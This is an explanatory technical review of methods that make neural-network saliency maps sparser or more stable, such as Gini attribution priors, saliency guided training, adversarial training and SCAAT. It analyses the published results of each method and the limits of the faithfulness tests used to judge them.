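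Some gradient penalties don't make features compete. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised large gradients only for features that people had marked as irrelevant. They did not try to enlarge the gradients of relevant features, because those gradients should often be small for inputs far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. If every feature is marked as irrelevant, the penalty shrinks all the gradients, as Drucker and Le Cun did in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data.

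Three common penalties treat the same scores differently:

| Scores of two features | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values (L1) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 and 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0 |

The sum of squares is lower for the even map than for the concentrated one with the same total, so penalising it discourages concentration. L1 is the same for both maps, but penalising it can still produce zeros because it lowers small scores as strongly as large ones. A network can reduce either sum by shrinking all its gradients, as in the last row. Entropy depends only on each feature's share of the total, so one feature can gain share only if another loses it.

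*Understanding Deep Neural Networks through Input Uncertainties* (2018) added an entropy penalty of this kind, computed on each example's sensitivity scores, with λ = 0.001. The resulting networks predicted new data better than ordinary networks of similar design. This shows that the penalty can improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that the networks used fewer features.

### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call any penalty on a model's feature scores an attribution prior. They argue that plain gradients are a poor basis for such a penalty because the model's output can saturate. For example, if the output equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger values, the gradient at x = 3 is zero, although changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

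Integrated gradients avoid this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplying by the distance. The slope between 0 and 3 is 1 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 3 × ⅓ = 1. In general, the scores of all features add up to the difference in output between the two inputs.

The method needs a reference input and between 20 and 300 gradient computations per map, which is too slow for training. Erion and colleagues replaced the fixed reference and the evenly spaced steps with random draws:

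expected gradient of feature i = average of (x_i − r_i) × ∂f/∂x_i, with the derivative taken at r + α(x − r)

Here r is a random training example and α is a random number between 0 and 1. In the example with r = 0, a single draw gives 3 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise, which averages to the correct score of 1. One draw is very noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of training steps. Erion and colleagues found that one draw per example was enough for training. This adds one gradient computation to each step.

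They also compared the scores with other methods' scores on synthetic data. One test masked the features with the highest positive scores and measured the change in output. Expected gradients scored 3.61, integrated gradients 3.54, plain gradients 0.04 and a random ranking −0.05. The first version of the paper, *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019), also lists gradient-times-input, at 3.47. Most of the advantage over plain gradients therefore comes from multiplying by the feature's value, and integrating along a path adds little on these data.

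### The Gini penalty on health data

To make a model rely on fewer columns, Erion and colleagues penalise a low Gini index:

penalty = −2 × G(s_1, …, s_p), where s_i is the average absolute score of column i over all patients

Because the penalty averages scores across patients before computing the Gini index, it favours a model that uses the same few columns for everyone over one that uses a different column for each patient. For example, if one patient's scores are (1, 0) and another's are (0, 1), each map is as concentrated as it can be, but the average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a Gini index of zero.

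Erion and colleagues object to the usual alternative, an L1 penalty on the network's weights, for two reasons. First, a column with small weights in the first layer can still have a large effect if later layers amplify it. Second, L1 can favour the less sparse model, because it penalises one weight of 1 more than ten weights of 0.05. The Gini index favours the single weight.

They tested the penalty in 2019 on a US health survey of 13,000 people, predicting from 118 columns whether each person would be alive ten years later. Each network had only 100 patients for training and 100 for choosing λ, with the rest held out for testing, and the experiment ran 200 times with new random samples. The Gini penalty gave both the highest AUC and the most concentrated scores among the main methods compared. Dividing their paired test statistics by √200 gives the size of each advantage, measured in standard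 deviations of the difference between runs:

| Gini penalty on expected gradients, compared with | Advantage in AUC | Advantage in Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1.57 | 3.24 |
| L1 on all weights | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| L1 on first-layer weights | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| L1 on gradients | 1.29 | 2.83 |
| Gini penalty on gradients | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 0.81 | 2.40 |

If the differences are roughly normally distributed, an advantage of 0.31 means a higher AUC in about 62 per cent of runs, and 1.57 means about 94 per cent. The improvement over L1 on all weights is therefore statistically clear but modest. In the last two rows, replacing either expected gradients or the Gini penalty lowered both the AUC and the concentration, so both parts of the method contribute.

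Training directly raises the Gini index, which partly explains the advantage in concentration. The higher AUC is independent evidence that the penalty improved the model. But these networks had more input columns than training patients, so ignoring columns could reduce overfitting, and the benefit may not carry over to large datasets.

Better accuracy also doesn't show that a concentrated map is the true one. In the same paper, Erion and colleagues predicted how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, using a penalty that gives related genes similar scores. This penalty spread credit over groups of genes, and it too improved predictions significantly across ten retrainings. Using a randomised gene network gave no significant gain. When several features carry the same information, the choice of penalty can determine whether the map is concentrated or spread out.

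### Saliency guided training

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, use gradients to decide which features to hide, then penalise any change in the output. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every feature.
2. Replace a fixed share of the features, those with the lowest gradients, to get a masked input X̃.
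3. Run the network on both the full input X and the masked input.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss:

loss = prediction loss on X + λ × KL(f(X) ‖ f(X̃))

If the network predicts (0.9, 0.1) for the full review and (0.6, 0.4) for the masked one, the KL divergence is 0.23. If the masked prediction is (0.88, 0.12), it is 0.002. The number of masked features is fixed, so one feature can leave the masked set only if another enters it, which makes features compete by rank. The gradients determine only which features to mask, so training needs no second derivatives.

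As printed, the procedure sorts gradients by their signed values, which would mask the most negative ones first. Elsewhere, the paper treats strongly negative gradients as informative, so sorting by absolute value would fit its purpose better.

Ismail and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout. In images and time series they replaced masked features with random values, and in text they replaced each masked word with the nearest earlier word that had a high gradient. The masked share depended on the data, and accuracy hardly changed in the 2021 tests:

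| Data | Share masked, % | Accuracy, ordinary training, % | Accuracy, saliency guided, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 50 | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Bird photographs | 50 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| Film reviews | 60 | 88.9 | 89.8 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 80 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| e-SNLI (sentence pairs) | 70 | 90.3 | 90.7 |

However, training on CIFAR-10 took more than three times as long, with 124 passes through the data at 75 seconds each, compared with 118 passes at 24 seconds. Training also required twice as much memory.

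Ismail and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring pixels in images of handwritten digits with black, the background colour, and recorded how fast accuracy fell. With gradient maps, the area under the accuracy curve was 46 per cent smaller after guided training, meaning that accuracy fell faster. They limited this test to digits because other images have no natural neutral pixel value. Even for digits, the curves changed when they used the average pixel value instead of black or retrained the network after removing pixels.

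The results for text are weaker. The table gives the scores for gradient maps:

| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Saliency guided | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness (high is better) | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.056 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency (low is better) | 0.042 | 0.013 | 0.294 |
| FEVER | Comprehensiveness | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| FEVER | Sufficiency | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
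| e-SNLI | Comprehensiveness | 0.117 | 0.126 | 0.058 |
| e-SNLI | Sufficiency | 0.420 | 0.387 | 0.366 |

Both measures improved clearly on film reviews but barely changed on FEVER. On FEVER and e-SNLI, randomly chosen words preserved the prediction better than the words with the highest gradients did, even after guided training.

The improvement in sufficiency is also partly a direct result of the training objective. Guided training teaches the network to give the same answer when only the high-gradient words are left in place, and a sufficiency test measures nearly the same thing. Comprehensiveness is better evidence, because the network is never trained to change its answer when the top words are removed. But comprehensiveness still depends on the model's confidence, since a probability of 0.95 can fall further than one of 0.80.

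For time series, Ismail and colleagues built ten synthetic datasets in which a known block of cells carried the signal. They measured precision (how much of the map falls on that block) and recall (how much of the block the map finds), each relative to a random ranking. The table gives the averages for integrated gradients:

| Network | Precision, ordinary → guided | Recall, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
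| LSTM | −0.083 → −0.024 | 0.062 → 0.121 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.188 → 0.245 | 0.185 → 0.198 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.233 → 0.291 | 0.191 → 0.210 |
| Transformer | 0.061 → 0.044 | 0.182 → 0.176 |

Transformers did not benefit. Their precision fell for five of the six saliency methods tested and their recall fell for four, although the paper's supplement states that their recall improved.

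Even where the scores rose, they measure something closer to localisation than to faithfulness. In one dataset, the signal occupies a block of 900 of the 2,500 cells, and every network classified almost all the examples correctly. A network could do that using only a small part of the block. A faithful map of such a network would have low recall and would score worse than an unfaithful map that covered the whole block.

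### Contrasting the true class with its closest rival

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2021), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, wanted maps that stay the same when someone makes tiny changes to an image. Their class-contrastive penalty uses two maps of integrated gradients, one for the true class and one for the most confusable class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. A softmax over the pixels turns each map into weights:

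penalty = KL(uniform ‖ rival's weights) − KL(uniform ‖ true class's weights)

The first term is lowest when the rival's map is flat, and the second lowers the penalty as the true class's map becomes less flat. For example, on four pixels, true-class weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 diverge from a flat map by 0.43, and rival weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 diverge by 0.05, so the penalty is 0.05 − 0.43 = −0.38. Flattening the rival's map completely would lower the penalty to −0.43.

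Distance from the uniform distribution is an imperfect measure of concentration. Weights of 0.3333, 0.3333, 0.3333 and 0.0001 have a divergence of 1.74, four times that of the first map, although three pixels share nearly all the weight. The softmax also compresses differences. If one pixel of a 28 × 28 image scored 1 and the other 783 scored 0, its softmax weight would be 0.0035, compared with 0.0013 for each of the others.

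Sarkar and colleagues combined this penalty with a second one, which discourages changes in the map, and with adversarial training, which trains on deliberately perturbed images. They tested stability by perturbing each test image to change its map as much as possible without changing the predicted class, then measuring how many of the top pixels stayed the same:

| Training | Flowers: accuracy, % | Flowers: top pixels kept, % | Clothing: accuracy, % | Clothing: top pixels kept, % |
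|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76 | 8.12 | 90.86 | 39.01 |
| Adversarial | 83.82 | 55.87 | 85.73 | 46.12 |
| With the map-change penalty only | 82.35 | 68.41 | 85.44 | 79.11 |
| With both penalties | 83.09 | 69.50 | 85.45 | 81.50 |

The last two rows differ only in the class-contrastive penalty, which added 1.1 points of overlap on flowers and 2.4 on clothing. Most of the gain in stability came from the other components.

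A stable map can still be unfaithful, and the main experiments include no erasure test. To check quality, Sarkar and colleagues compared their maps with those of an ordinarily trained network. On flower images, the rank correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.72 for adversarial training alone. They read this as a sign that the penalties don't distort the explanation. But the two maps describe different networks, and a penalty that sharpened the scores without changing their order would also give a high correlation.

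### Using fewer features or only changing the scores

A penalty on the map can work in two ways. The network may learn to depend on fewer features, or it may keep the same dependence and change only its gradients. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns, coded 1 and 0, and the right output is 1 only when both are 1. Three formulas give identical outputs on every possible row:

| Formula | Gradients at (1, 1) | Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | Drop in output when either column is set to 0 |
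|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (3x₁² − 2x₁³)x₂ | 0 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| x₁⁹x₂ | 9 and 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 |

All three models depend on the columns equally. The second formula is flat in x₁ at both 0 and 1, so its gradient map puts all the weight on x₂. Training with a gradient penalty could therefore switch the model from the first formula to the second without changing any predictions. Integrated gradients aren't affected by the switch, because the path crosses the steep part between 0 and 1.

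The third formula raises the Gini index of both maps from 0 to 0.4, again without changing any prediction. Expected gradients reduce the distortion but don't remove it. With all four rows as equally likely references, the scores for the third formula are 0.475 and 0.275, when they should both be 0.375. So path-based scores are harder to distort than gradients, but the network's behaviour between real inputs can still affect them.

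Saliency guided training is less exposed to this problem because its penalty depends on outputs rather than gradients. Replacing x₁ with 0 changes the output by 1 under all three formulas, so rewriting the formula doesn't lower the penalty. However, a network could learn to recognise and ignore the random values that training puts in masked pixels, while still using those pixels in natural images.

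Separating the two possibilities requires changing the features and comparing the effect on a penalised and an unpenalised network. In the health data, the low-scoring columns could be replaced with values from other patients. If the penalised network depends on fewer columns, its AUC should fall less. The published AUC gain shows that the penalty changed the predictions, which merely rewriting the formula could not do, but it doesn't show how many columns those predictions depend on.

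Erion and colleagues came closer with a synthetic experiment added to the 2021 journal version of their paper. They report that penalising expected gradients removed a model's dependence on one of two correlated features more effectively than penalising plain or integrated gradients. This tests dependence, but the designer specified which feature to remove, which is a different task from making a network choose a few features for itself.

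The digit test of Ismail and colleagues does measure the effect of removing features, and in that respect it is the best evidence for any of the three methods. But each network lost pixels in the order its own map ranked them, so a faster fall in accuracy can mean that the map ranks pixels more accurately, that the network depends on fewer pixels, or that it copes less well with missing strokes. Removing the same pixels from both networks would help distinguish these explanations.

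Later work gives another reason to measure dependence directly. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) argues that a network trained to have small input gradients can still rely on fragile patterns specific to one class, because the penalty is computed for one class at a time and does not account for inconsistencies between classes. The argument is about penalties that shrink gradients rather than concentrate them, but a Gini penalty computed for a single class has the same limitation.

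*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, notes that the results of erasure tests depend on the size of the erased patches, the values that replace them, and whether the tester tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) found that a different penalty on explanations improved localisation in brain scans, but erasure tests gave mixed results.

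## Adversarial training and sparse gradients

A saliency map can become concentrated even when the training loss contains no term for it. Adversarial training has this effect, although engineers use it for another purpose: to protect networks against changes that are too small for people to notice but make a network misclassify an image. Each training step works as follows:

1. Find the change to the input, of at most ε per feature, that raises the prediction loss most.
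2. Update the weights to reduce the loss on the changed input.

No simple formula gives the worst change for a deep network, so training usually approximates it with projected gradient descent. This method takes several small steps that raise the loss and trims any part of the change that exceeds ε.

### The linear case

A linear model shows why this procedure can favour concentrated maps. Suppose the model scores an input by Σ w_i x_i, and the label y is +1 or −1. The margin, y Σ w_i x_i, is positive when the model is right, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Changing feature i by δ_i changes the margin by y w_i δ_i. The most harmful change within the limit is δ_i = −ε y sign(w_i), which lowers the margin by ε|w_i|. Applying it to every feature gives

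worst-case margin = y Σ_i w_i x_i − ε Σ_i |w_i|

The last sum is the L1 norm of the weights. In a linear model the weights are also the gradients, so adversarial training implicitly penalizes the L1 norm of the gradient map.

The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0, 0, 0) both have a Euclidean length of 1, but their L1 norms are 2 and 1. With ε = 0.1, the worst change therefore reduces the margin by 0.2 for the model with even weights and by 0.1 for the model with concentrated weights. On the input (1, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓) with label +1, both models start with a margin of 1 and a logistic loss of 0.313. The attack raises the losses to 0.371 and 0.341, respectively. Adversarial training therefore favors the concentrated model on this input, while ordinary training favors neither.

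This preference depends on the attack having a limit on the change to each feature (an L∞ attack). If the limit is instead on the Euclidean length of the whole change (an L2 attack), both models' margins fall by 0.1, which is ε times the Euclidean length of their weights. The preference also requires features of unequal value. On the input (1, 1, 1, 1), weights of 0.25 each give the same margin as weights of (1, 0, 0, 0), and an L∞ attack reduces both margins by 0.1, so it doesn't favor using one of four equally useful features over using all four.

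Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, worked out which features lose weight. They define a feature's strength as the average of y x_i, after centring the feature so that its averages in the two classes are equal and opposite. If the feature is independent of the others within each class and its weight has the right sign, the expected change in that weight is at most proportional to

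strength − ε

With ε = 0.1, a feature of strength 0.04 therefore loses weight on average. A feature of strength 0.5 can gain weight, although the formula gives only an upper limit. Once a weight reaches exactly zero, attacking its feature has no effect and the weight starts to grow again, so the weights of weak features should hover near zero. The theorem describes a single training step, not the finished model.

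The threshold ε is the same for every feature, whereas the threshold in sparsemax depends on the scores of the competing features. Features compete more loosely in adversarial training because each has to exceed the same minimum strength rather than share a fixed total.

Chalasani and colleagues also proved that for one-layer networks, adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on unstable explanations. The penalty uses integrated gradients to explain the change in loss between the original input and a nearby one, and takes the largest total score that any allowed change to the input can produce. In the example, the totals of 0.058 and 0.028 are the increases in loss. The penalty therefore measures how much the loss can increase but doesn't directly measure how much the two inputs' maps differ, and the argument that these quantities are close is informal.

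### Sparser maps in trained networks

The 2020 conference version of the same paper tested the effect on five datasets. It compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on the network's weights, using integrated gradients for the maps. The table gives the rise in the Gini index and the loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs, both relative to ordinary training:

| Data | Gini rise, adversarial | Accuracy lost, points | Gini rise, L1 on weights | Accuracy lost, points |
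|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.06 | 0.8 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 4.7 | 0.008 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.081 | 0.57 | 0.022 | 1.51 |
| Mushrooms | 0.06 | 2.5 | 0.06 | 2.6 |
| Spam | 0.17 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.1 |

The L1 penalty works almost as well as adversarial training on the mushroom and spam models, which are logistic regressions whose weights determine the map directly. On spam it is arguably the better choice, since its Gini rise is only 0.02 smaller and it loses 0.8 points less accuracy. The image models are deep networks, in which many layers of weights combine to produce each gradient, so shrinking individual weights barely concentrates the map. Adversarial training instead acts on the network's response to its input.

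The results show that adversarial training makes maps sparser and lowers accuracy by between about half a point and five points. They don't include an erasure test, so they don't show whether the networks use the features that keep their scores.

### A theorem for two-layer networks

The linear argument extends roughly to deep networks. Close to a given input, a smooth network behaves like a linear model whose weights are its gradients, so a small attack lowers the margin by about ε times the L1 norm of the gradient. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned this rough argument into a theorem for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. They analyse the loss

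prediction loss + ε × V + λ × weight decay

V measures how far an input change of at most ε can move the output towards the wrong class, divided by ε and averaged over the training examples. Weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights.

The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples n and the number of neurons m grow while ε and λ shrink towards zero. The best networks under this loss then approach a classifier with the lowest possible expected prediction loss. (Strictly, some subsequence of them does.) Many classifiers may share that lowest loss, and the limit is one of those that minimise

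average L1 norm of the gradient + α × complexity

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and complexity is the smallest weight decay penalty that an arbitrarily wide network needs to compute the same function. For a linear classifier, the expression reduces to the L1 norm of the weights plus α times their L2 norm, so the hidden penalty from the linear case reappears.

The theorem needs several assumptions:

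- There are two classes, and their data have continuous densities that together cover the whole input region.
- The loss changes at a bounded rate, as cross-entropy does, and always giving the same answer is clearly worse than the best classifier.
- Some function that wide networks can represent achieves the lowest possible loss.
- Training finds the best network, or comes close enough to it.
- ε shrinks at the same rate as λ, and slowly compared with the growth of n and m.

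One permitted choice is m = n and ε = λ = n^(−1/3). The proof requires log(n)^(3/2) / (ε√n) to approach zero as n grows, but with this choice it is still about 5 at a million examples, so the theorem describes a limit that is far from reached at that size. The theorem also applies to a method closely related to adversarial training rather than to adversarial training itself. The two methods are equivalent for certain losses but not for the cross-entropy loss used in the experiments, where Lunk and colleagues found that they behave similarly.

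As with an explicit L1 penalty, a network can lower this norm by shrinking all its gradients equally, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a concentrated map. Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient to vanish entirely at many inputs far from the decision boundary, where a gradient map would show nothing.

Their two-feature experiment illustrates the selection. Labels in the central square of the data are random, so every boundary through it is equally accurate. Ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary. Training against L∞ attacks produced a boundary with stretches parallel to the axes, where the output depends on only one of the two features. Training against L2 attacks produced a roughly diagonal boundary.

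Hoyer sparsity, the measure used for images, is 0 when all the gradients have the same size and 1 when only one is nonzero. Shrinking all the gradients by the same factor doesn't change it. A two-layer network that separated frogs from ships scored 0.12 after ordinary training, with or without weight decay. The score rose to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the loss in the theorem. Even these maps are far from sparse, since a long list of random numbers from a normal distribution also scores about 0.20.

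In deeper networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large photograph collection, gradients became sparser as ε grew. Training with the smallest attacks increased sparsity and kept accuracy close to that of ordinary training, while larger attacks lowered accuracy. Most gradients were very close to zero, but few were exactly zero. L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 lowered the gradients' L1 norm without raising their Hoyer sparsity, which fits the linear derivation and shows that gradients can shrink without becoming more concentrated. Lunk and colleagues did not test faithfulness.

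### Two kinds of stability

Sparse maps are more useful if they stay the same when nothing important changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training improves one kind of stability and worsens another. They trained an ordinary version of each network, an adversarially trained version, and an adversarially trained version with a smoothing block after its first convolutional or residual block. The smoothing block blurs each channel of the internal representation with a 3 × 3 filter, mixes the blurred channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original representation.

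Input-side stability is the visual similarity between the maps of an image and a noisy copy that gets the same prediction. Adversarial training improved it on all three datasets, and smoothing improved it further. Output-side stability compares the change in the map with the change in the network's raw outputs:

relative output stability = largest value of (relative change in the map) / (change in the raw outputs)

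The maximum is taken over nearby inputs with the same prediction, and lower is better. A high value means the explanation changed even though the output barely changed. The next table gives the results for gradient maps, averaged over 1,000 images that all three versions classified correctly. Accuracy is measured on the whole test set.

| Data | Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
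|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, % | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| | Gini index | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | Relative output stability | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, % | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
| | Gini index | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Relative output stability | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | Accuracy, % | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| | Gini index | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
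| | Relative output stability | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Part of the decline in output-side stability may come from the measure. It divides each score's change by the score itself, so changes in tiny scores, which are common in sparse maps, count heavily. If a two-pixel map goes from (1, 0.01) to (1, 0.03), the relative change is 2, although the map looks the same. The measure also divides by the change in the network's outputs, which adversarial training trains the network to keep steady. If the outputs change half as much and the map changes as much as before, the result doubles. We can't separate these effects from a real loss of consistency using the combined figure alone.

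Smoothing recovered only some of the lost stability. In the main results, the smoothed networks were slightly less stable than the ordinary ones in all six comparisons, three with gradients and three with integrated gradients. One comparison is uncertain because the paper gives two values for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network with integrated gradients, 4.36 and 4.16, and the ordinary network's 4.25 lies between them. With a mean or median filter instead of a Gaussian one, the smoothed networks were more stable than the ordinary ones on ImageNette, but results on Fashion-MNIST were mixed.

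The mathematical case for smoothing is also limited. Bhusal and colleagues analyse a model of the form H(w · x), where H is a smooth function, and show that its gradient map changes faster where H curves more sharply. But every gradient map of such a model is a multiple of w, so the input can change the map's brightness but never the ranking of its pixels. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why deep networks highlight different pixels for similar inputs.

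These networks lost much more accuracy than those of Chalasani and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 they lost 10.4 points, compared with 0.57, and a likely reason is the stronger attack. Bhusal and colleagues allowed pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The earlier paper's limit of 1.0 makes sense only on a scale from 0 to 255, which would make it about 25 times smaller. Attack strength can't explain the 25.5-point loss on ImageNette, where the limit was only 1/255. That network also classified only 12.2 per cent of attacked images correctly, so it is a poor example of a robust network.

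Bhusal and colleagues did test faithfulness, using a deletion test called ROAD, which fills each gap with a noisy estimate from the surrounding pixels to make the altered images look less unnatural. A higher score means that the network's performance fell faster:

| Data | Map | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Gradients | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
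| | Integrated gradients | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gradients | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| ImageNette | Gradients | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Adversarial training clearly raised the ROAD score on CIFAR-10, raised it for only one kind of map on ImageNette, and lowered it slightly on Fashion-MNIST. Larger increases in concentration did not consistently bring larger increases in the score. The Gini index of the gradient maps rose most on Fashion-MNIST, by 0.20, but faithfulness did not improve there. On ImageNette, smoothing raised the ROAD score of gradient maps from 0.13 to 0.19, while their Gini index rose by only 0.01. Each column also describes a different network, so a higher score may mean that the network performs worse on images with filled-in pixels.

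People liked the new maps better in a study of 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. Each student rated the gradient maps of 20 images from all three versions on a five-point scale. The average rating for "sufficient information" rose from 2.08 for ordinary networks to 2.99 for adversarial ones and 3.33 with smoothing. Trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. Both ratings measure plausibility. The students trusted the adversarial networks more even though those networks were about ten points less accurate on the two datasets in the study, which illustrates the risk that Jacovi and Goldberg described.

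### Attacking only the low-scoring pixels

Ordinary adversarial training attacks every pixel, including those that the network needs. Xu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *SCAAT*, use the saliency map to choose which pixels to attack. For each image, training finds the share q of pixels with the lowest gradient scores and searches for the small change to those pixels that most alters the prediction. It then minimises

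prediction loss on the original image + λ × divergence between the two predictions

The divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence used in saliency guided training, which also hides low-scoring features. SCAAT looks for the worst small change instead of inserting random values, and it adjusts q for each image. It raises q by one step if the network still classifies the attacked image correctly and lowers it otherwise. It therefore attacks a larger share of the pixels in images that are mostly background.

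The linear example shows how strong the incentive is. If ε is 0.1 and the attack covers the three lowest-scoring of four features, it reduces the margin by 0.15 when each weight is 0.5, but doesn't reduce it when the weights are (1, 0, 0, 0). The attack also can't change the one useful feature, which helps preserve accuracy.

In the 2023 tests, a ResNet-18's accuracy fell only from 91.0 to 90.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 68.7 to 68.2 per cent on ImageNet. Saliency guided training reached 89.2 and 65.3 per cent. On PCAM, a set of tissue images, the AUC rose slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933. The Gini index on ImageNet rose from 0.455 to 0.601, but training took 2.5 times as long. A single-step attack reduced the training time to 1.4 times the original and still gave a Gini index of 0.578.

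The faithfulness results look spectacular. Xu and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of each image with random pixels, either the highest-scoring regions or the lowest-scoring ones, and measured the average drop in the prediction score. Their main measure is the ratio of the two drops, which rose from 2.18 to 960 on CIFAR-10. They print the ratio and the drop for the lowest-scoring regions, and multiplying these gives the drop for the highest-scoring ones:

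| Data | Training | Drop, lowest-scoring regions | Drop, highest-scoring regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.220 | 0.48 | 2.18 |
| | SCAAT | 0.0002 | 0.17 | 960 |
| PCAM | Ordinary | 0.0032 | 0.25 | 78.1 |
| | SCAAT | 0.0002 | 0.24 | 1,030 |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 0.085 | 0.33 | 3.84 |
| | SCAAT | 0.0010 | 0.31 | 321 |

The entire improvement comes from the lowest-scoring regions. Replacing the highest-scoring regions had less effect than before on all three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the effect was barely more than a third of what it had been. Training had also directly taught the network to ignore changes to low-scoring pixels. The test is still informative because it inserts random pixels, while training makes only small changes. It is good evidence that regions with low scores under SCAAT hardly matter, but it doesn't show that the map finds the most important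 regions any better.

### Whether gradients rank the right pixels

A more direct test of the ranking predates SCAAT. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients. They made two copies of each dataset, one with only a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels and the other with the same share of the lowest-ranked. They trained a new network on each copy and subtracted the accuracy with low-ranked pixels from the accuracy with high-ranked pixels. A random ranking gives a difference of zero on average, and a negative difference means the low-ranked pixels were more informative.

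Adversarially trained networks passed this test fairly consistently, whether they were trained with L2 or L∞ attacks. Ordinary networks often failed badly, although simple ones passed on a dataset of house numbers. Because the test trains new networks, it measures how much information the pixels hold about the label. Its results apply to the original network only if networks of the same design learn to use similar pixels, as Shah and colleagues assume.

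To check the result, Shah and colleagues built images with a handwritten digit in one half and a meaningless square pattern in the other, in random order. Only the digit determines the class. Gradients highlighted both halves in ordinary networks, but only the digit in networks trained with L2 attacks. They call the fault feature leakage, because the map of one image marks places where other images have their digits. They also proved that it occurs in ordinary networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

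The ordinary networks' maps may still measure sensitivity accurately. If a network checks both halves for digits, a new stroke in either one can change its output, even though the square pattern contributes nothing to the prediction. Adversarial training discourages sensitivity to such small changes, so the gradient becomes a better guide to what contributes to the prediction.

This improvement doesn't seem to depend on a sparser map. Shah and colleagues found that adversarial training with L2 attacks improved the ranking in tests that included CIFAR-10, but Lunk and colleagues found that it did not raise Hoyer sparsity on CIFAR-10. The comparison is indirect because the two papers trained different networks.

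## Competition between classes for each pixel

Adversarial training improves gradient maps by changing the network, so it can't be used to explain a finished network as it is. Class competition can, because it compares the saliency maps of several classes without changing the network. A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for every class, and a saliency map usually explains only one of these scores.

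### Why maps of different classes look alike

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with softmax, so only the differences between logits matter. Logits of 4 and 2 give the first class a probability of 0.88, as do logits of 104 and 102. A pixel that adds 5 to every logit doesn't affect the prediction, but it gets a high score in every class's map.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) illustrates the problem with a network that reads handwritten digits. When the network was given a 3, the gradient-times-input maps for several digits, including 5 and 7, all clearly showed the 3. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025), Walter, Vreeken and Fischer consider the use of logits a main cause of such unspecific maps. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that conspicuous features drive explanations, whether or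 not those features are informative about the label.

A map can look right for a class even when the network hardly uses that class's features. *Towards Measuring Bias in Image Classification* (2021) found that networks in one two-class task relied mainly on the features of one class. The maps for the other class still scored well on localisation, but an erasure test did not confirm them.

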